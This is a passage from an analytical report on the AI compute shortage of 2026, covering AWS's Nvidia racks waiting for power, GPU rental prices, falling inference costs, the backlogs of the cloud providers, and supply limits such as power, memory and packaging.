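Power also arrives unevenly, which the monthly average doesn't show. A site might get nothing for months, then 300 MW in a single day when a new substation opens. If AWS had no new power for its GB300 racks for two months, 1,500 racks costing $6 billion would pile up. They could all go into service soon after the next substation opened, if it was at the right site. So AWS could meet its annual power target and still fill its warehouses for part of the year.

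AWS can't always solve the problem by sending the racks to another site. That site must have liquid cooling, and its power may already be committed to another customer. If the racks are meant to work together on one large model, they also have to be close enough to share a fast network.

### How many racks are waiting

The number of racks in storage depends on how fast they arrive and how long each one stays. Once deliveries are steady, the relation is simple:

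value in storage = value delivered per month × average wait in months

At $3 billion a month, an average wait of two weeks means about $1.5 billion of racks are in storage at any time. An average wait of two months means $6 billion, and six months means $18 billion. AWS's expected deliveries would be the same whether the wait was two weeks, which would be ordinary logistics, or six months, which would be a serious planning failure.

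The reported emails and recording don't give the average wait, so nobody outside Amazon can tell which of these figures is right. They also don't show how many of the expected racks arrived or what share went straight to a data center.

The date of the emails sets a rough upper limit on the amount in storage. If AWS began receiving racks this way in August and deliveries matched the forecast, about $11 billion worth had arrived by the end of October. The amount in storage was probably well below that, since it would reach $11 billion only if AWS had installed none of them by then.

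The installation rate Jassy gave in October, one AI chip about every 14 seconds, comes to nearly 190,000 a month. The GB300 deliveries would be less than a third of that. But Jassy's figure includes Trainium chips, so AWS could be installing Trainium quickly while Nvidia racks waited for electricity.

龙 sees a possible clue in Amazon's attempt to sell $8 billion of Nvidia chips to investors and lease them back, because August's $5 billion and September's $3 billion add up to that amount. The match is probably a coincidence, because the chips Amazon tried to sell were in data centers, not warehouses. 龙 also acknowledges it is unclear whether those chips are GB300s.

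### Two million more GPUs

On 26 August, the same month as the emails, AWS and Nvidia announced plans for 2 million more GPUs. Amazon says AWS will deploy them in 2027 and 2028, on top of the more than 1 million it had already planned to add starting in 2026. The new GPUs will be Blackwell Ultra (the generation in the GB300 rack), Rubin and Rubin Ultra, according to Insider Monkey's *AWS Plans 2 Million More NVIDIA GPUs*.

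Two million GPUs over 24 months is about 83,000 a month, about 1.5 times the 54,000 in the worked example. If each needed as much power as a GB300 GPU, they would need about 4.4 GW in total, or 185 MW more each month. That is probably an underestimate, since each new generation of Nvidia's data center GPUs has tended to use more power per chip.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to take up to 7 GW of Trainium capacity. Together with the 4.4 GW for the GPU plan, that makes 11.4 GW, almost as much as the 12 GW AWS would gain by doubling from the assumed starting point. The GPU plan runs through 2028 and Anthropic's agreement through 2036, so the periods don't match exactly. Even so, the two labs' Trainium commitments and Nvidia's GPUs could account for most of an expansion that size.

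AWS will need some of the power in particular places. The companies also plan AI facilities for the United States government, with 100,000 GPUs on infrastructure secure enough for classified work. AWS presumably can't put those machines in any ordinary hall that has power, or let a commercial customer use the secure halls in the meantime.

The plan may mean that AWS expected to solve its power problem by 2027, since it would have less reason to want more GPUs if it thought the warehouses would keep filling. Amazon says demand had exceeded its expectations since the earlier plan. AWS may also have signed up early because it feared losing its place in Nvidia's queue, as it did with Early Rack Receipt. The plan is therefore better evidence of how much computing Amazon hopes to sell than of how much it will be able to power.

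### How AWS can be sold out with chips in storage

Suppose AWS plans to open a 100 MW hall in October and signs a customer for all of it. In August, AWS receives 625 racks, which cost $2.5 billion, and stores them nearby. Then the electricity company says the connection will be three months late.

From August to January, the racks sit in a warehouse and generate no revenue, though the hall is fully sold. If another customer asks for 100 MW in November, AWS has to refuse, even though it has enough GPUs in storage to fill the order. Using them would require another powered hall, and if AWS had one, it would put the first customer there.

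AWS capacity can be sold out while Nvidia servers wait for electricity, and both may even have the same cause. When power is the scarcest part, customers book all the powered space in advance, and additional servers sit unused until more power is available.

The evidence favors a shortage of power over excess buying as the reason the racks are idle. If AWS had bought more than its customers wanted, it would have empty halls with power and would be trying to slow deliveries. Business Insider's sources instead described sites with space but no power, and the emails forecast $3 billion of racks a month with no end date. This evidence comes partly from unnamed people and can't exclude some overbuying.

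The stored racks are consistent with Jassy's statement, but part of the scarcity seems to come from AWS's own difficulty in getting data centers ready. If AWS had connected more power on time, it could have used those racks and might have had more capacity left to offer.

Customers who have already signed mainly risk late delivery. OpenAI's $38 billion agreement with AWS includes GB300 servers, and AWS aimed to fulfill it by the end of 2026. At the assumed price, the deliveries forecast for August to December would contain about 306,000 GPUs, so some of the racks in storage may well be meant for OpenAI. If they are, AWS has to move them from warehouses into powered halls by 31 December to meet its target.

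## What rental prices and customers' experience show

If AI computing is as scarce as Jassy says, customers should be facing higher rents for accelerators or being turned away by providers more often.

Whether customers notice higher prices or refused requests depends on how the provider sets its prices. Suppose a provider has 1,000 GPUs free, and customers want 1,500 at $4 an hour. If it raises the price to $6 and a third of the demand drops out, everyone still willing to pay gets a GPU. If it stays at $4, it has to refuse requests for 500 GPUs, and the 1,000 it has go to whoever asked first or kept asking. At $5, customers may face both a higher price and some refusals.

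Marketplaces and small GPU clouds can change their prices quickly, so a shortage there should raise rental prices. AWS changes its list prices less often, and Jassy has promised not to make long-standing customers pay for the AI boom. A shortage at AWS should therefore lead mainly to refused requests for capacity, which are much harder to count from outside the company.

### What the rental indices cover

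Silicon Data's index of rental prices for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, stood at $6.01 per GPU-hour in mid-October 2026, about a week before the podcast. That was 40% above its January low of $4.29 and just below its March record of $6.11, according to 龙.

The figure excludes the largest clouds, including AWS. It can still provide indirect evidence, because customers whom AWS turns away may try a neocloud and push up rents there. But neocloud rents could also rise because of the neoclouds' own problems with power or memory. In addition, the index tracks GPUs rented for immediate use, while Jassy was talking about capacity sold months or years ahead.

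GPU spot rents don't always rise when the large clouds run short of capacity. *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, published in August 2026, points out that the large clouds were reporting capacity shortages while B200 spot rents held flat. Spot rents did not rise until later.

Other indices cover more of the market. SemiAnalysis collects prices from the large clouds, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, adds its own surveys of contract prices, and publishes an hourly weighted average for each of three Nvidia GPUs, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. These averages blend quite different products, since an hour on a marketplace and an hour under a long contract can have very different prices.

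Advertised prices can also mislead. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October neocloud customers were paying $2.74 an hour for the H100, an older Nvidia GPU, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, 29% more. The level of any one index therefore means little, and its changes over time are more useful.

### Rents cooled in November

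The most recent prices give less support to the idea of a lasting shortage. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an index of completed rentals from the firm Ornn. Rents for the B300, the GPU in the GB300 rack, fell 24% from mid-October to late November. From early to late November, rents fell 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200.

SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its own data centers, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's older H200s, which SpaceX is now offering to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply that is testing the belief that demand for Nvidia's chips is insatiable.

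Even after the fall, B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August, according to Parekh. Some prices were also rising. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85 in the week to 28 November, and reports increases for the H100 and H200. The $9.52 is an implied price from a different measure, so it can't be compared directly with Silicon Data's $6.01 to calculate a rise since October.

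SpaceX may also be an unusual seller. Most of its leases are short, and many of Nvidia's next chips will arrive in 2027, so it has reason to find new customers quickly, even at a lower price. Its new price for small clusters is about what its largest customers already pay, which suggests that small buyers no longer pay a premium, but not that the chips have become cheap.

Cheaper GPU rentals in November don't cancel contracts that AWS signed earlier, so they are weak evidence against Jassy's statement about 2027. They matter more for 2028, because AWS may still have to sell much of that year's capacity, and a customer who expects rents to keep falling has less reason to commit now.

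### Old chips that hold their price

A GPU's rental price normally falls as it ages, because newer chips do more work for each dollar of electricity and floor space. The H100's price was falling this way until mid-2025. Silicon Data's H100 index fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025).

Neocloud customers paid $2.74 in October 2026, more than that June price, even though the chip was 16 months older and Nvidia had released much faster ones. The two figures may come from different indices, so the exact rise is uncertain, but if the price had kept falling at the earlier pace, it would have been well below $2.

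Some sellers also raised their list prices. In early 2026, the neocloud Lambda increased its H100 price from $2.99 to at least $3.99, and Verda increased its price from $2.29 to $3.25, according to Cantech's *Why GPU Cloud Pricing Is So Confusing in 2026*. Cantech sells cloud services itself, but customers can check these public prices.

A broader survey of posted prices gives a more mixed result. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks 17 GPU models at 75 providers and sorts them by age:

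| GPU group | Median, October 2024 | Median, November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 | +157% |
| Released 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 | +19% |
| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 | −40% |

The first row overstates the rise in prices. The newest group includes the B200 and B300, which customers could hardly rent anywhere in October 2024, so much of the increase probably comes from the addition of expensive new models. The middle row is more informative because most of those GPUs were already on the market in 2024. They cost slightly more after two years, when they should have cost much less. The oldest GPUs did get cheaper despite the shortage.

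Strong rental prices for older chips are good evidence that demand exceeded supply for much of 2026. They also make Jassy's estimate of a three-year payback more plausible, since a server that holds its rental price can keep bringing in revenue after its first contract ends.

### What AWS charges

AWS cut its H100 prices by 44% in June 2025, according to Cantech. The cut does not necessarily contradict the capacity shortage AWS was reporting at the time. The old price was about $12.29 per GPU-hour, more than five times Silicon Data's market rate that month, so few customers who could go elsewhere would have paid it. Jassy was also describing power as the main constraint then, and H100s installed in data centers already had power.

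The cut brought the on-demand price to about $6.88 an hour per H100. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AWS was charging $55.04 an hour for a server with eight H100s, which is also $6.88 each. AWS therefore seems to have kept this price the same while some neoclouds raised theirs.

IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists AWS's Capacity Blocks, which are short reservations for accelerators, at $5.97 per H100. That is 13% less than the on-demand price, but customers have to pay in advance.

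| Way of renting an H100 in autumn 2026 | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Neocloud, price actually paid | $2.74 |
| Median advertised price | $3.53 |
| AWS Capacity Block | $5.97 |
| AWS on demand | $6.88 |
| Google Cloud on demand | $11.06 |

AWS can charge more than twice what neoclouds charge, partly because many customers already keep their data and software on AWS. Large customers also often negotiate unpublished discounts. AWS's high prices are therefore weak evidence of scarcity.

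The lack of a price increase is also weak evidence against scarcity. If demand for H100s grew in 2026 while AWS kept its on-demand price at $6.88, more customers would have competed for the same servers, and the shortage would have led to failed requests instead of a higher price. IntuitionLabs found the same Capacity Block price in every region AWS listed, so AWS was not adjusting that price for local shortages either.

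### When AWS has no server to give

AWS doesn't put on-demand customers in a queue when they get its insufficient-capacity error, so those who try again an hour later have no advantage over customers asking for the first time.

The error is different from a quota error, which a customer gets when it reaches the limit AWS sets for its account. AWS can return a quota error even when it has thousands of free servers, and raising the quota doesn't create any servers. Customers who complain that AWS "won't give us machines" may be confusing the two errors.

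The engineers who discussed Jassy's remarks had trouble getting even ordinary EC2 servers, and InfoQ reports that they described similar constraints at other providers. If this is common, the shortage has spread well beyond AI chips. That is plausible because ordinary servers also need memory, power and floor space, and AI agents run many of their tools on ordinary processors.

People who discuss an article about a shortage are a biased sample, because engineers who couldn't get servers are more likely to comment than those whose servers started normally. Suppose 100,000 customers each request a server and 0.5% of the requests fail. If only 30 of the 500 affected customers post about it, the discussion looks like a general breakdown even though 99.5% of requests succeeded.

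Automatic retries can make the shortage look even worse. A program that asks for one server every minute for an hour without success records 60 failures, though the customer lacks only one server. But complaints leave out affected companies that have stopped asking, or that keep servers running overnight because they fear not getting them back. Keeping those idle servers also makes the shortage worse for other customers.

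A fair way to measure availability would be to request the same types of server in every region at random times for several months and record the share of requests that succeed. AWS has the records to calculate this share for all its customers but doesn't publish it, and no independent survey appears to have measured it.

SemiAnalysis polls neoclouds and buyers about GPU rents and helps AI labs find clusters. Its article *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs. The firm sees many more deals than a typical engineer, but it also sells data about this market and benefits from interest in it. Its surveys cover GPU rentals, so they can't confirm the complaints about ordinary servers.

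The accounts InfoQ gathered show that requests for on-demand servers sometimes fail, but not how often or whether failures have become more common. The failures could reflect a general shortage or just high demand for a few server types in a few places.

### Cheaper answers from dearer chips

While GPU rents rose, the cost of getting an answer from an AI model fell. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year.

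One of their examples is a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price had fallen 750-fold, much faster than the average.

Estimates of the annual fall in price vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that put the fall at 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, puts it at about 60-fold for answers of equal quality, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*.

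A falling cost per answer does not contradict a rising rent, because the two measure different things:

cost per answer = rent per GPU-hour ÷ answers per GPU-hour

Suppose a GPU rents for $4.29 an hour and produces 1,000 answers in that time, so each answer costs 0.43 cents. A year later, the rent is $6.01 an hour, but better software and a smaller model of the same quality let the GPU produce 18,200 answers an hour. Each answer then costs 0.033 cents, about one-thirteenth as much as before, even though the rent has risen 40%.

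Better chips explain only part of the improvement. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the amount of work the world's AI chips could do for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much, because of hardware features such as memory and faster links between chips. That is far short of 13-fold, and Dylan Patel also credits most of the progress of the past three years to the models.

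In the example, demand for GPUs would rise only if customers wanted more than 18 times as many answers as before. Even if they wanted ten times as many, it would fall. An 18-fold increase is a lot, but *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

When last year's performance becomes cheap, many customers also move to a stronger model that produces longer reasoning and uses more computing for each answer. The 13-fold fall applies to a customer who keeps asking the same questions and is satisfied with the same score, so the average customer's bill can still rise.

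Parekh reports that B200 rents rose 48% from late August 2026, while the price of Anthropic's tokens fell 49%. A company that rented all its GPUs at market rates and cut its token price by 49% would have to sell 2.9 times as many tokens per GPU-hour to keep the same ratio of sales to rent. Anthropic's long contracts protect it from some of the increase in rents.

The 13-fold figure is also hard to reconcile with Jassy's explanation of why companies have been slow to add AI to ordinary business software. He said inference was still about ten times too expensive. At 13-fold a year, the cost of a given result falls tenfold in about eleven months, but Jassy expected the change to take five to seven years. Perhaps these companies need better models than they can now afford, or perhaps cost is a smaller obstacle than Jassy thinks and most of the time goes into rewriting the software and persuading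 people to trust it.

### Who loses when large buyers commit first

Buyers who can't commit for years pay much more. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what data center companies earn from one megawatt of AI capacity under different contracts:

| How long the customer commits | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40 million |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22 million to $50 million (estimate) |
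| Three years | Over $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

A megawatt can run about 450 GB300 GPUs, under the same power assumptions used for the stored racks. On that basis, the short contracts cost about $10 per GPU-hour and the cheapest five-year contract about $2.50. The gap is partly fair compensation for the risk five-year customers take, since they must keep paying even if rents collapse. Some of the long contracts may also predate the rise in rents.

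A small firm often can't take the cheaper deal. A start-up with eighteen months of cash, for example, can't credibly promise to pay for five years. Even at SpaceX, before the November cut, a small cluster cost at least 25% more per GPU than large customers paid.

University researchers usually work with a fixed grant, so they get less computing time when prices rise. A group with $100,000 could rent a B200 for about 23,300 hours at the January price but only 16,600 hours in mid-October. It would have to drop more than a quarter of its experiments or use older chips.

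Customers who need capacity at short notice may lose the most. A company whose new app suddenly becomes popular needs servers within hours, and it had no reason to reserve them a year earlier. AWS holds back on-demand capacity for such customers, but they all share it, and one company may need more than is free that day.

The large labs may also keep getting stronger. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) and Dylan Patel discuss the argument that the two labs will outbid others because they earn more from each unit of computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while the world's AI computing power is growing 2.6-fold. If the price of computing stays the same, the two labs' combined share of that computing power has to rise.

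Small customers who only need answers are in a much better position, because they can buy them from a lab by the token and benefit from the falling cost without renting a GPU. The hardest hit are those who need the chips themselves, for example to train their own model, study how models work or keep sensitive data off a lab's servers.

They may also get some relief when the labs move on to newer chips. The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up are still good enough for most academic research and many start-ups, but SpaceX would have to be willing to rent them out in small numbers.

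## Whether other suppliers are short too

A customer that AWS turned away in 2026 could try Microsoft, Google or Oracle, the other large American cloud providers, but all three also reported more demand than they could serve that year.

### Microsoft, Google and Oracle

Microsoft was already short of capacity in October 2025, and its executives expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026 (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*). At the end of July 2026 they still expected it to continue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. By then Microsoft had doubled its total capacity in two years, adding a gigawatt in the latest quarter. AWS also plans to double its capacity, between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027, but Microsoft's experience suggests that AWS could do so and still be short.

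Wheatley (2026) reported in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48% to $33.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, despite delays at some outside providers. Microsoft rents some of its computing from other companies, so it can run short of capacity when one of them opens a data hall late.

Microsoft's capital expenditure was $45.2 billion, against a forecast of more than $50 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). Late deliveries may explain part of the gap, but lower prices or a change of plan could too, so the gap is weak evidence either way about whether Microsoft is short of capacity.

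Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed rivals that rely on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). He said Microsoft would still take large orders if the price was right and would otherwise wait. This doesn't mean Microsoft has capacity to spare, because a provider that can fill its data centers with thousands of smaller customers can refuse an AI lab that wants a discount.

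*Alphabet 2Q26* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that in July demand for AI computing at Google was outpacing capacity and the cloud division's backlog had reached $514 billion. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and that its parent company, Alphabet, spent a record $51.4 billion on capital expenditure and had free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet has also signed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet would be unlikely to commit itself for so long if it expected a glut in 2028, though it could be wrong.

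Oracle builds data centers for OpenAI and others. Between June and August 2026, its customers' demand for AI computing grew faster than its supply, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)AI豪赌迎来回报* (2026). Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in those three months. 龙 reports that Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, told analysts the contracts would bring in no revenue before the 2028 financial year. That year starts in June 2027, so Oracle's customers, like those of AWS, are buying computing well before they can use it.

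Maxson expects about half of Oracle's $664 billion backlog to become revenue within 36 months. That is about $111 billion a year, more than the roughly $90 billion in revenue the whole company expects this financial year. Oracle therefore has to open new data halls quickly just to meet the contracts it has already signed.

### Comparing the order books

The table compares the providers and CoreWeave, the neocloud discussed below. The last column is each backlog divided by four times the latest quarter's revenue, which shows how many years of current sales the company has under contract.

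| Provider | Revenue in latest quarter | Growth on a year earlier | Backlog | Backlog in years of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $578 billion | 3.1 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2 billion | 48% | $677 billion | 2.6 |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $514 billion | 4.2 |
| Oracle (cloud infrastructure) | $7.4 billion | 121% | $664 billion | 8.6 |
| CoreWeave | $3.7 billion | 168% | $132.5 billion | 9.0 |

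These figures cover somewhat different businesses and dates. The backlog in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release covers everything the company sells to organisations, including office software, so the table compares it with the $63.9 billion quarterly revenue of all Microsoft's cloud products rather than Azure's alone. Oracle's backlog covers the whole company, and the last column uses company-wide revenue. Google Cloud's revenue also includes office software. Its backlog is from the end of June, while Oracle's latest quarter ended in August and the other companies' in September.

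But the differences are too large for definitions alone to explain. Oracle and CoreWeave have signed contracts worth eight or nine years of their current revenue, compared with about three years for AWS. The two smaller clouds also have less income from older businesses to fall back on if construction goes wrong.

The backlogs add up to about $2.6 trillion, but this overstates what the final customers will pay. If a laboratory signs a $10 billion contract with Microsoft, and Microsoft rents the servers from a neocloud for $8 billion, the two providers report a combined backlog of $18 billion for the same servers, although the laboratory will pay only $10 billion.

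### CoreWeave

CoreWeave almost exclusively rents out Nvidia GPUs, so it is a good test of whether a full order book protects a supplier from losses. After the third quarter of 2026, it had a backlog of about $132.5 billion, and its revenue had grown 168% in a year. It still lost $709 million that quarter, with net interest costs of $846 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Those interest costs equaled 23% of revenue. Without them, CoreWeave would have made a small profit before tax.

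CoreWeave plans $37 billion to $39 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 but expects revenue of only $13 billion to $13.3 billion, so it has to borrow heavily. By comparison, Amazon's operating cash flow covered about 80% of its capital expenditure in the twelve months to September.

Delays are much more dangerous for a company that borrows on this scale. Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of servers with $200 million of its own money and $800 million borrowed at 10% a year. Once the servers are running, the customer's payments easily cover the $80 million of annual interest. If the hall opens six months late, the neocloud pays $40 million in interest with no income from those servers, losing a fifth of the money it put in, even though its backlog is unchanged.

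CoreWeave has also been short of capacity. In November 2025 it cut its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer was late with a data center. CoreWeave still had the customer, but it could not charge for computers it had nowhere to install.

CoreWeave's shares fell in October 2026 despite its backlog. Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that third-quarter results and a higher forecast for the year stopped the slide. In *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* the next day, Dina (2026) quoted an analyst who still called the company "a structurally challenged business". Lenders usually charge more for unsecured debt, which has no collateral, because they have no claim on particular servers or contracts if the borrower fails.

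Customers are now supplying some of the money. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow, and expects about $9 billion of prepayments, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). If CoreWeave includes the advances in that cash flow, as companies usually do, its operations would have used cash without them.

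The prepayments are good evidence that computing was scarce. A customer who pays early loses interest on the money and may lose the money itself if CoreWeave goes bankrupt, so it would be unlikely to agree if another provider had machines ready on ordinary terms. The prepayments also mean that CoreWeave's weak finances aren't evidence against a shortage, since its difficulty is in financing as much capacity as customers want.

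Amazon and Alphabet are less exposed to this problem than CoreWeave because they can borrow far more cheaply and have other profitable businesses. A late data hall costs them some profit but can threaten a neocloud's survival. Global Data Center Hub argues that the largest clouds avoid the problem by paying for data centers out of operating cash. That was accurate a few years ago, but Amazon and Alphabet have both had negative free cash flow in 2026.

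### The limits they share

All these companies depend on the same electricity grids and many of the same manufacturers. If one gets a transformer or a batch of memory sooner, another often has to wait longer.

In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency expects data centers worldwide to double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. The agency lists slow grid connections among the main limits, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the agency does not expect all of them to go ahead.

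The extra 500 terawatt-hours a year that the agency expects from all companies worldwide by 2030 equals about 57 GW running day and night. Cleanview counts 44 GW of Amazon projects under development in the United States, or about three quarters of that growth. Data centers don't run at full power all the time, and some of Amazon's projects will open after 2030, but the companies' plans still can't all fit within the agency's forecast.

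Some developers try to avoid the wait by generating electricity on site. Oracle plans to power a data center in New Mexico with fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, but it must first wait for an air permit. For another site, in Wisconsin, Oracle is still working out the grid supply with the state's electricity regulator. According to 龙, analysts asked whether both sites would be late, and Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, replied that construction was going well and that neither site affected this year's forecasts.

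Transformers and gas turbines are scarce too. A large power transformer commonly takes two years or more to arrive, and a large gas turbine can take longer. Only a few companies make the biggest turbines, and they have been cautious about building factories because earlier booms ended badly for them. A transformer ordered in December 2026 would therefore probably arrive too late for a data hall due to open in 2027, whichever cloud provider ordered it.

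The memory shortage has spread furthest beyond AI. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips on top of each other to move data faster. It takes roughly three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and the same few companies make both. When they shift production to high-bandwidth memory, they make about three fewer gigabytes for everyone else for each gigabyte they add for accelerators.

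The memory shortage also affects companies that don't buy accelerators. Microsoft's revenue from devices and from Windows licenses sold to computer makers fell 22% in the third quarter, and Wheatley reports that Nadella blamed computer prices, which had risen with the cost of memory and storage. New memory factories take years to build, so manufacturers that haven't already started building can do little to relieve the shortage in 2027.

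Advanced packaging mounts a processor and its stacks of memory close together on a common base and joins them with thousands of very fine connections. A manufacturer that has finished processors and memory still can't ship an accelerator if it lacks packaging capacity. Intel said shortages of packaging, memory and other components had held back its shipments in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). Intel has its own packaging plants, so owning some capacity doesn't remove the limit. Amazon's Trainium also needs packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so designing its own chip reduces Amazon's dependence on Nvidia but not on packaging and memory suppliers.

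Skilled workers are the slowest to add. An electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, so someone who starts now will qualify around 2031. Until then, the main way for a company to get more electricians at one site is to take them from another. Oracle is building its very large Abilene campus in West Texas, where AWS is already paying for workers' housing.

These shortages don't all limit supply at the same time. In late 2026 AWS had Nvidia racks it couldn't yet power, so more packaging capacity would not have helped it at those sites. Intel, by contrast, could have shipped more processors if it had had the parts. A provider that solves its power problem may be short of memory a year later.

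### Signs that the shortage may be smaller

Microsoft, like AWS, has had GPUs sitting idle for lack of electricity, which is a symptom of the shortage. In autumn 2025, Satya Nadella said that Microsoft had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked finished data centers with power.

Chips that are installed and powered but unused would be much stronger evidence against a shortage. Oracle reported that 97.9% of its GPUs were in use between June and August, according to 龙. That figure probably counts any rented GPU as in use, even if the customer leaves it idle. A company that rents 1,000 GPUs for fear of losing them and keeps 400 busy would then count as using all of them, so the industry may have many rented GPUs sitting idle. Customers would give these up only once they felt sure of getting them back.

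The evidence on demand for older GPUs is mixed. Oracle renewed or resold every GPU whose contract ended in those months at 20% above the original price, even though most were at least four years old and near the end of their expected life. But Oracle rented out far fewer GPUs four years ago than it does now, so the sample is probably small, and the quarter ended before rents for several Nvidia chips fell in November. SpaceX's search for new tenants for 50,000 older GPUs is more recent and less encouraging for sellers.

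Investors have misread cancelled leases before. In February 2025 analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data center space, and many investors concluded that it had overbuilt. By October, as Foley reported, Microsoft was telling them it would be short of capacity until at least the following summer. A company may give up a lease because the site is in the wrong place or the landlord can't get power for it. It is hard to conclude much from a cancellation without knowing whether the company replaced the capacity elsewhere.

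Duplicate requests are harder to rule out. Suppose a laboratory needs 1 GW for 2028 and asks AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle for it. Each sees 1 GW of demand, and if all four are nearly full, each may truthfully tell investors that it is turning customers away. The industry appears to be 4 GW short when it is only 1 GW short. Once the laboratory signs with Oracle, it drops the other three requests.

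This weakens claims about unmet demand, including Jassy's statement that even $220 billion of spending would leave some customers waiting. It weakens the backlog figures much less, because a customer who signs four contracts has to pay for all four. Anthropic, for example, owes minimum payments to AWS and Google separately.

Customers can still sign for more capacity than they turn out to need, and several providers rely on the same few customers. Anthropic's commitment to Google equals about 24% of Google Cloud's backlog at the end of June, a larger share than at AWS. OpenAI has large contracts with AWS, Microsoft and Oracle. So the four clouds' order books are not independent evidence that demand will last. If either lab's sales disappointed, several providers would have spare capacity in the same year.

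The case for a general shortage in 2026 and 2027 is still strong. Customers are paying in advance and renting old GPUs, and providers with very different customers and finances all say they are short of capacity. The case for 2028 is considerably weaker, because much of the evidence consists of promises by companies whose income is not yet large enough to cover them.

### What looks particular to AWS

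Power, electrical equipment, memory, packaging and skilled labor limit every large provider, so they don't explain why some have grown faster than others. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose by about $15.6 billion in a year, from a much smaller base, while AWS's rose by $13.0 billion. Office software probably accounts for at most a small part of Google's increase. Google seems to have found more capacity to sell than AWS did, or to have earned more from each unit of it.

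AWS does not appear to be building more slowly than its competitors. It added an average of 975 MW of power capacity a quarter in 2025. Microsoft added about a gigawatt in the second quarter of 2026, and Oracle delivered 850 MW to customers between June and August, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. The measures differ, because Oracle counts computing that customers have received, while AWS counts power that may not yet have servers attached. AWS also has the largest cloud business, so a gigawatt increases its capacity by a smaller percentage than it would Oracle's.

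Some of AWS's shortage comes from its business decisions. Microsoft rents computing from outside providers and accepts the risk that they will be late. Oracle lets some customers bring their own hardware or pay in advance, which leaves it with less to finance. Jassy has argued against renting from neoclouds because the margins are so low, and he has promised not to use higher prices to ration capacity among longstanding customers. AWS could probably have offered somewhat more capacity in 2027 by accepting lower margins, but neoclouds' data centers need the same transformers and electricians, and many of those data centers are already full.

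## How analysts and investors read the claim

Amazon's shares did not rise in the days after Jassy said on a podcast that AWS was largely sold out through 2027. On 28 October, three trading days after the podcast came out, they closed at $254.60, 3% below their close on 19 October. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite rose about 0.5% over the same period. But investors had many other reasons to buy or sell Amazon in those weeks, so the fall is weak evidence that they doubted him.

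### The share price

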